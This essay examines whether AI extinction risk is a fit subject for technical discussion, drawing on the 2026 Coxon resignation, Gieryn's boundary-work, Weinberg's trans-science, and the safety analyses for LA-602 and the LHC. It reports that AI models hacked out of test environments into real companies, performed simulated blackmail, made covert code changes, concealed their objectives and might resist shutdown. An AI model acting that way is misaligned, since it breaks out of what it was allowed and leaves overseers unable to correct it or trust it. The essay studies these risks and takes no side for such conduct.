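# Whether extinction by AI is a fit subject for technical discussion

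## What is claimed when people say AI could kill everyone

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. Alan Turing voiced a forerunner of it in 1951, and in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a version of it. Other AI researchers reject it, some with arguments and some with jokes or insults. The dispute mixes three questions: whether the claim is true, whether anyone can study it, and whether a particular conference, journal or mailing list should spend time on it. Someone who doubts the claim may still think it can be studied, and even a person who believes it may not want it discussed at a workshop on compilers.

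An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term therefore also covers a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, and some stricter ones require the performance of the top one percent of skilled adults on non-physical tasks. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Many who expect one think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

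A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put his between 10 and 25 percent. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Nolan describes Amodei's as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Lichtenberg describes Hinton's as the odds of a catastrophe, which many people might survive. Both figures are personal judgements, and neither article attaches a date to them.

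### Four claims in one sentence

"AI could kill everyone" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The strongest claim is that AI will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, defend it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even they predict this only if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, which they want governments to prevent.

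A weaker claim is that there is a substantial chance AI will kill everyone. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reproduces the post. Someone with that estimate can still think humanity will probably survive.

The claim that the chance is large enough to study is weaker still. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group, and his colleagues claim little more than this in a study published in November 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* ("95 scenarios of catastrophe through AI"), they screened 3,184 documents and kept the 58 that described at least one complete path to an existential outcome, by which they meant extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or a locked-in dystopia.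 From these they drew 95 scenarios in eight categories. They warn that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how likely it is. For each family of scenarios they set out the sequence of events, so that experts can judge how realistic each step is and watch for early signs of it. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely could use the list to identify the step in each scenario that they expect to fail.

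The last claim is that existing systems already show relevant faults. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic called Cognitive Oversight, made it in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him on models from several developers that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds results from Anthropic's own controlled experiments, including simulated blackmail, covert changes to code and help with fraud. The experiments and the break-ins deserve different weight. In an experiment, researchers create the temptation, and critics can ask whether it resembles anything a model would meet in use, whereas the break-ins reached real computers. Human error played a part in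 the break-ins, since Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the test environments were misconfigured in a way that left a route to the internet. But the models also took steps that no one had requested, which is the kind of fault alignment research is meant to prevent.

Refuting one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others. Suppose a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares produces a training method that, on good evidence, gives a superintelligence an 80% chance of being harmless. "Everyone dies" would then be false, but the remaining 20% chance of disaster is well within what Hubinger said. The case for research would be stronger, because researchers could work on the definite question of what distinguishes the harmless cases from the disastrous ones. To refute the claim that the danger is worth studying, the critic would have to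 show either that the chance of disaster is negligible or that research could neither reduce it nor estimate it.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a "rogue" superintelligence implausible, and so leave another route to catastrophe unexamined. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger comes from the power a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. It does not depend mainly on the system escaping control. Nielsen may be wrong about this other route, but an argument against rogue machines would not show that he is.

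The opposite mistake, treating a fault in a present model as proof of the extinction claim, is just as common. A model breaking out of a test does not show that anyone will die, let alone everyone. The extinction claim also requires arguing that such faults persist or worsen in much more capable systems, and that those systems could do far greater damage than present ones. Hubinger himself calls the risk from present models low and worries about their successors.

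### From 1951 to 2025

The claim has changed in content as well as in standing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not mention killing, and he did not think the matter pressing. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect "remote", though likely within a thousand years if it came at all.

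In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism he called an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better one. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety in AI, quotes his conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early form of the alignment problem, and Good did not say how to meet it.

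Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued there that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. That same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two others wrote in *The Huffington Post* that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history as well as the biggest.

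In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The News International's *AI's dark side* (2026) counts hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures among the signatories, including the heads of US laboratories. The statement contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed on all three could sign it. Signing it meant supporting more than study, since a global priority takes money and probably law, but it did not commit anyone to a figure like Hubinger's. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were less reserved and presented the strongest version of the claim to general readers.

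### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

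Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10 percent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the estimate is his own, not an official company one.

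The two men agreed on less than the exchange suggests. Coxon reported what other people believe, used the word "could", and set a limit of about four years. Hubinger gave a probability for the period to 2036. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2033 could accept Hubinger's figure and reject Coxon's date. Gulf Daily News noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out, so his post contains no chain of events for a critic to test. In a CNN interview quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said current models might damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity.

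The posts are mainly evidence of sincerity. Marks and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account, and so did Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation adds that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that the posts were marketing, although he still held shares in OpenAI. But sincere people can be wrong. Responding to the posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. A handful of safety researchers at one company also cannot speak for the field, though there have been attempts to measure its opinion with surveys.

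The size of the audience is not evidence that the warning is true, either. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar warning, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public anger at data centres had grown in the meantime. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Even so, within about two days the US senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

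In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, which appeared on 26 October, Anthropic itself warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a further warning that models could "resist shutdown". A company has legal reasons to list even remote dangers, and Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how probable extinction is. The remark about measurement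 is more specific, and it matters for research because a clean test result becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe if models hide their aims more skilfully.

Coxon grew less sure of his decision to leave. At Stanford University in November, he said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He defended keeping his OpenAI shares at the same event but, after public ridicule, promised a few days later to give their value to AI safety organisations. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, he joined protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. He told the news agency AFP there that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, as reported in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He said he would ideally do safety research but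 thought there was not enough time for it: "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem."

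## What makes a danger a fit subject for technical discussion

Coxon's remark that the danger was now a political problem and no longer a technical one assumes that people can tell the two apart. People who complain that extinction by AI is not a "legitimate" subject for engineers make the same assumption, and "legitimate" has at least four meanings.

A subject can be legitimate in the sense that people can raise it without being mocked or excluded. It can also be legitimate in the sense that people can make progress on it with technical methods, meaning experiment, measurement and calculation. It can be credible, meaning that a sensible person would give it more than a negligible chance. And it can deserve the time of a particular forum, whose members could discuss other things instead.

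A claim can be a fit subject in one of these senses but not in another. In 2008 physicists studied in detail whether a new particle accelerator near Geneva could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The question was well suited to technical methods, and they concluded that the danger was not credible. An asteroid strike is a credible danger and its risk can be calculated, but the organisers of a workshop on compilers would be right to refuse a talk on it, and nobody would think they were dismissing the danger. A refusal is easier to misread when the talk is about extinction by AI. People may conclude that the claim is absurd, even if the organisers refused the talk because it did not fit the programme. Accepting the talk may also look like endorsing the claim.

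In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. By that standard, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be far too high to ignore.

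An obvious objection is that anyone could then get attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe, a problem known in this literature as Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Sceptics dispute those probabilities, so the second reply is unlikely to persuade them. The appeal to expertise is sounder, but it leaves open who decides which people are experts.

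### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead studied how scientists themselves draw the line. He used the term boundary-work for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science and use them to mark some other activity as non-science.

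Scientists describe science differently depending on the rival they are contrasting it with. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, called science empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion. Many Britons thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to science, and when Tyndall contrasted science with engineering, he called it theoretical and praised it as a form of culture that needed no practical justification. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is all of these things.

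Boundary-work can also push out people who claim to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the bumps on a skull show how large each organ is. George Combe, their champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, wanted recognition as a scientist, but the city's anatomists kept him out. The university denied him its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed phrenology. The anatomists stood to lose authority, because phrenologists claimed to have the only complete science of man and Combe told his audiences to judge phrenology by their own observations, which left no special role for experts.

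But Combe also gave a bad answer to a good objection. He believed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so exact measurements did not count against it. His opponents had both a professional interest in excluding him and a sound reason to do it. The same may be true of a computer scientist who calls talk of extinction unscientific, and exposing the interest does not refute the reason.

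Gieryn found that scientists also used boundaries to escape blame. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against government controls on scientific communication by separating university research from the technology that others made with it. But to show that research deserved support, the panel stressed how much technology depended on research. An AI conference that welcomed papers on making models more capable but ruled the consequences out of scope would be drawing a similar line.

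### Trans-science

Some questions would stay open even if everyone drew the boundary honestly. In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions of fact "trans-scientific" when they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. In one of his examples, a radiation dose of 150 millirem, slightly less than the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent if the effect is proportional to the dose. Confirming this by direct experiment with 95 percent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

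Weinberg's example of nuclear reactors is closer to the present subject. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident by drawing a tree of possible failures and using the known reliability of each component. The result might be one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg thought such figures "obviously suspect", because nobody could prove that the tree included every way of failing, and checking them by experiment would mean running a thousand reactors for 10,000 years, which was impractical.

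Weinberg also showed how to divide such a question. If every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had taken further precautions. Science can settle that, and the experts agree on it. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and Weinberg thought that nobody could really answer that question.

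In his account, science may be unable to answer a question because an answer would cost too much, because the subject is too variable (he mentions the behaviour of a particular person), or because the question is really about values. A reader objected in a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, that he had mixed up questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters in practice for AI, because it gives us reason to research the questions that science cannot answer yet and to make decisions about the others without waiting for it.

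### Working tests

These two papers suggest how to decide whether technical people can do anything useful about an alleged danger. Those who warn of it should state a mechanism, meaning a sequence of events that would cause the harm. Some of the steps should be open to experiment or calculation. There should be people with expertise relevant to those particular steps, which eminence in a neighbouring field does not guarantee. Finally, some possible finding should lead somebody to act differently, such as by cancelling an experiment, adding a safeguard or dropping the subject.

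A danger can pass all these tests and still be imaginary, because the tests concern only whether people can investigate it. A claim can also pass at first and fail later. Phrenology had a mechanism and made predictions that an anatomist could check, so a learned society had reason to give it a hearing. The society had much less reason after Combe replied to Hamilton, because no measurement seemed likely to change Combe's mind.

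### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". On that view, if physicists had found that this could happen, they would have had to give up the bomb even in the middle of a war.

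The mechanism was definite. An explosion heats the air until nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react. The reactions release energy, which heats the neighbouring air, and so the fire spreads. It can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so the question is which rate is higher. Hot electrons lose energy quickly by radiating it away.

In 1946, the year after the first nuclear explosions, three scientists from the project compared the energy gains and losses in report LA-602. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worst. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted as often as their physical size would allow. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, and Inside Science quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions "is likely to be started". The margin narrowed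 at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much bigger than any then under consideration could produce them. The electrons in such a large volume of hot air would also lose more energy to the light passing through it.

Much of the analysis still rested on judgement. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, and the three scientists could not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

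Pessimistic assumptions protect against a wrong figure for a process that the scientists have thought of, but not against leaving a process out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes such an omission by weapon designers at Los Alamos, who were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because their model had neglected the part played by lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

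### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and his colleagues were mainly concerned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2008 it was about to start colliding protons at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. According to some speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions, the collisions might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed directly. A black hole that did not evaporate might, in principle, grow by absorbing the matter around it.

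*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) bases its case for safety chiefly on cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike the Earth from space. Since the Earth formed, over 3 × 10²² of them with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit it without destroying it. That is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

The physicists acknowledged a gap in the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast, and if it had no electric charge it might pass straight through the Earth. One made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. So the physicists looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If stable black holes could form and grow quickly, cosmic rays would have had visible effects on such stars long ago. In the theories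 where growth is slow, the Earth would go unharmed for billions of years. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no conceivable danger.

This is a strong safety argument for something that nobody had done before, and Ord and colleagues praised its thoroughness. They still thought it incomplete, because a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A stands for "the argument is sound", then

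P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

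Allowing a one in a thousand chance of error is not harsh. By one estimate, biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of their papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, had a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the planets and stars we see. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if the laws of nature allowed such disasters, anyone alive would be living on a planet that had escaped them, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

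Nobody knows how to estimate one term in the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN review, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure can only be the probability of disaster if the physics is right, and nobody should be that confident that a disaster won't happen.

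Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Without a plausible mechanism, then, there is no reason to think the feared action is any more dangerous than its opposite.

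The LHC case also shows that the relevant experts may have a stake in the answer. CERN presented its 2003 safety panel as independent, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says it never described the 2008 group that way. The paper also says that all five members of that group came from CERN's own theory division, although the group's own review lists one of them at a Russian institute. Many experts on advanced AI also work for the companies that build it. Ord and his colleagues recommend that one team attempt an objective assessment while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams take turns criticising each other's work.

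### Asteroids

An asteroid's path does not depend on whether people take the danger seriously, and for a long time they laughed at it. Astronomers observe an object's position and velocity, apply a theory of gravity, and calculate whether it will hit the Earth. Even for asteroids, someone has to decide how detailed the model should be, for example whether to include the pull of other planets. Ord and colleagues put the annual chance of a large impact at roughly one in a billion, and note that governments still spend large sums assessing the danger.

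Asteroid impacts pass the test of changing a decision, because a predicted collision would be a reason to launch a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and altered its orbit. Even with better telescopes, deciding how much to spend on protection against such a rare event will still require a value judgement.

Asteroid impacts are accepted as a subject for technical discussion at odds that are tiny beside the 10 percent within a decade that Hubinger gave for AI. But the odds for asteroids come from a calculation, and Hubinger gave no calculation in the post.

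### The extinction claim, part by part

The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in 2015 that serious study of AGI safety was futile before anyone understood AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote his comparison with "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Littman did not object to raising awareness and scoping out possibilities.

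Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who set out to rebut the sceptics, answer that safety researchers have published a great deal and that AI is already in use. The volume of publication proves little, since people can write at length about things that do not exist. The second point is stronger now than it was in 2015, because researchers can look for the suspected faults in models that people use. Their findings may not carry over to a superintelligence, however, and Littman may still be right about that case.

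The extinction claim has parts that differ greatly in how far technical work can take them.

| Part of the claim | What technical work can do | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models have dangerous abilities | Set a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and count its successes | Whether success in a test means success outside it |
| Models act in ways nobody asked for | Run controlled experiments and investigate real break-ins | Whether the experiments resemble ordinary use |
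| Developers would notice | Plant known faults in a model and see whether inspectors find them | Whether a more capable model would hide its faults better |
| The faults will persist in later models | Compare successive models | Whether the trend continues beyond the models that exist |
| A superintelligence could kill everyone | Work out what a particular route would require in time, materials and access | Whether anyone has thought of all the routes, and how people would respond |
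| The probability that all of this happens | Check that a person's estimates are consistent with one another | Nearly everything else |

The tests of abilities and behaviour resemble ordinary engineering. The 95 scenarios that Slattery and his colleagues collected have improved the account of how AI could cause extinction, though no single field can judge all the steps. A computer scientist who can judge whether a model could escape from a test environment may be badly placed to judge whether a pathogen could kill everyone.

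By 2023, Price recounts, the subject had also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and that November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Price complained that AI still had no institutions with the authority to assess such warnings in the way NASA could assess warnings about the space shuttle. Governments have since filled part of the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, and the International AI Safety Report, which had a new edition in February 2026, reviews the scientific evidence for policymakers.

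Several developers have adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. A threshold ties a test result to a decision, at least on paper, but the company bound by it usually wrote it and can revise it. Official attention shows that the subject is respectable enough to discuss and that parts of it can be measured, but it does not make the extinction claim credible.

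The overall probability is hard to treat this way. Reactor engineers had reliability figures for most of their components, but no such figures exist for superintelligences. The outcome would also depend on what particular governments and companies chose to do, which is the kind of behaviour Weinberg thought science could not predict. Estimates can differ widely even for a machine that engineers have built and flown. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 put the risk at about one in 100.

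The formula that Ord and his colleagues applied to the LHC matters most for people who are nearly certain. An argument that AI cannot cause extinction yields a probability of zero only if the argument is sound, and the chance that it is flawed may be substantial. The same reasoning should lower anyone's confidence in a long argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent. But arguments about future AI are probably much less reliable than arguments about protons, so even a middling estimate could be far too high or far too low.

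Participants in a technical meeting can still divide the problem as Weinberg divided the problem of the reactor. They can ask whether a given inspection method would expose a model that was hiding its aims, and they don't need a view on p(doom) to answer. If a speaker offers a p(doom), the audience can ask where the evidence stops and the speaker's judgement begins. Weinberg thought a scientist's main duty in such debates was to mark that point. In the debate of his day over low doses of radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that science could not resolve the question. He thought the debate would have been far more sensible if both sides had admitted this at the outset.

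He wanted the public to help decide what science could not settle, and he believed that this had helped make American reactors safer. But he also thought that public discussion of an unlikely accident could make it seem much more plausible than the experts who first described it had intended.

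## How the claim is dismissed in technical forums

Weinberg wanted each side to mark where the evidence stopped, but many online replies to the extinction claim don't discuss the evidence at all. The same comment often contains both a dismissal, which refuses to weigh the claim, and an objection, which gives a reason against one of its premises. A reader who skips the rude comments will therefore miss some good arguments.

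Most of the examples below come from Hacker News and two Reddit forums, r/MachineLearning and SneerClub. Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers, who argued there at length about Coxon's resignation. r/MachineLearning is for researchers and practitioners. SneerClub exists to mock Yudkowsky and the community around LessWrong, the website where he published much of his work. It is not a technical forum, though some of its members say they have studied AI or worked close to the field. The examples come from too few threads to establish how common any reply is, but they show how people dismiss the claim and how others respond.

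### Insults

The bluntest reply is to call the claim, or the person making it, "retarded", a slur against people with intellectual disabilities. Before he and Ambartsoumean wrote their rebuttal of the sceptics, Yampolskiy wrote a paper of his own that lists dozens of milder insults, including "luddite", "paranoid", "AI weenies" and "mental masturbation". People can also dismiss the claim by laughing at it. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) recalls a White House briefing at which someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill literally everyone, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter.

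Someone who responds to the claim with "That's an idiotic idea" rejects it without giving a reason and treats it as not worth answering. This discourages others from asking for a reason, because they may be insulted next. A student who wonders why an AI would resist being switched off may decide to keep quiet. If enough people do the same, their silence looks like agreement that the question is foolish.

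Refusing to argue can still be reasonable. Physicists do not examine every new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out, but nobody has a comparable result about superintelligence. Even when a refusal is justified, a polite one takes no more time than a rude one.

Some dismissals combine an insult with an objection. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, describing "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" and saying that they "bloviate free of empirical inquiry". Readers can check the second remark by looking for evidence in what the two have written.

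SneerClub has a policy of not arguing. The rules of its successor forum describe it as "sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. One of the longest threads in the Reddit archive, *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, concerns the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. A user who defended Yudkowsky there reported that the moderators had banned him for disagreeing, and a moderator later locked the thread. A forum for mockery is entitled to such rules, but an outsider who finds few good defences of the claim there learns little about whether any exist.

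People who fear AI insult sceptics as well. In the same thread, one accused them of relying on "hopium", and another said scepticism was "like a religion to some of you". On Hacker News, a commenter dismayed by the lack of a government response to the recent break-ins compared the rest of humanity to primates.

Yampolskiy calls some of his opponents "deniers", explicitly comparing them to people who deny climate change, although he also calls sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings". The comparison is weak. Climate deniers contradict a large body of measurements, whereas Yampolskiy appeals to a consensus largely within the AI safety community, which many people joined because they already thought the danger was real. He concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is not as strong, since nobody can test a system that does not exist, and he accepts "skepticism" as the fair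 word for doubts about it.

### "The people who build it are not worried"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, responded to the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on behalf of "those of us shipping AI technology". According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he saw no path from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that would "turn evil". In the SneerClub thread about the extinction statement, someone who had ruled out extinction was asked how they could be so certain and replied, "Because I know how the technology works."

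Expertise like this is evidence if it matches the question. Yampolskiy points out that someone who knows all about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. Ng knew better than Musk or Hawking what the speech recognition systems of 2015 could do, so anyone who feared those systems had good reason to listen to him. But he had much less of an advantage in judging what AI might do after several more decades of research.

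In another SneerClub thread, *Reasonable sub for talking about the merits of AI x-risk arguments?*, someone who had studied AI gave a careful answer about whom to trust, proposing to divide the problem between fields. Computer scientists can say whether an AI could break into a system, security specialists can say whether the break-in would reach critical infrastructure, and political scientists can say how governments would behave if they raced to attack each other in this way. On this view, AI researchers are well placed to correct false statements about how the technology works, but they have no special authority over the rest.

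The same standard applies to experts who are alarmed. In the thread about the extinction statement, one commenter objected to relying on Hinton because he had only recently taken an interest in safety and had earlier said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The commenter took Stuart Russell more seriously because he had discussed the subject for years. This objection is a fair reason to give Hinton's name less weight, but it does not address any of his arguments.

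Another exchange in the thread was less fair. One user cited Hawking, and a second replied that practically every graduate student in machine learning knew more about AI than Hawking had. The first user pointed out that AI experts had signed the statement too. The reply was that no expert who had signed it should ever be taken seriously again. Under that rule, no expert could ever testify in favour of the claim, because agreeing with it would disqualify them as an expert.

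To assess Yudkowsky's credentials, *apologies if this is inappropriate here but I wrote an article* compared him with ten other researchers and ranked him eighth in citations, with an h-index of 13, which means that 13 of his papers had at least 13 citations each. It called him "mid", roughly a middling professor. It added that, except for Yampolskiy, the more often these experts were cited, the less they feared AI.

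Other members of the forum found problems with the method. The benchmark for a middling professor came from medicine, and citation habits differ between fields. One member's h-index was 8 in one database and 20 in another. Even a perfect count would only measure how often academics cite Yudkowsky. A correlation among eleven people is also very weak evidence about what a whole field thinks.

By 2026 it was no longer true that the people who build AI were unworried. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, the Anthropic team leader, as writing that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but admit their fear in private. His report of private conversations is hearsay, but Hubinger and Marks spoke for themselves. Neither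 their fear nor Ng's calm establishes whether the danger is real.

One commenter on Hacker News argued that Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, could not really believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction, because he had not resigned. Another replied that if the chance was 10 percent with him at the company and would be 13 percent without him, he should stay. The 13 percent figure was made up for the example, but the reply is sound. Hubinger's staying is evidence against his sincerity only if he thinks that leaving would not make things worse. Someone else suggested that he stayed because he was very well paid.

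### Science fiction and religion

Commenters in the SneerClub threads repeatedly use the terms "Skynet" (the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films), "cult" and "sci-fi". In doing so, they group the claim with stories that nobody is expected to believe.

A claim's resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and that made real ones neither more nor less likely. Fiction does matter when judging a person's testimony. If someone fears AI only because of a film, their fear is not evidence about AI, but that doesn't weaken the arguments of people who have other reasons.

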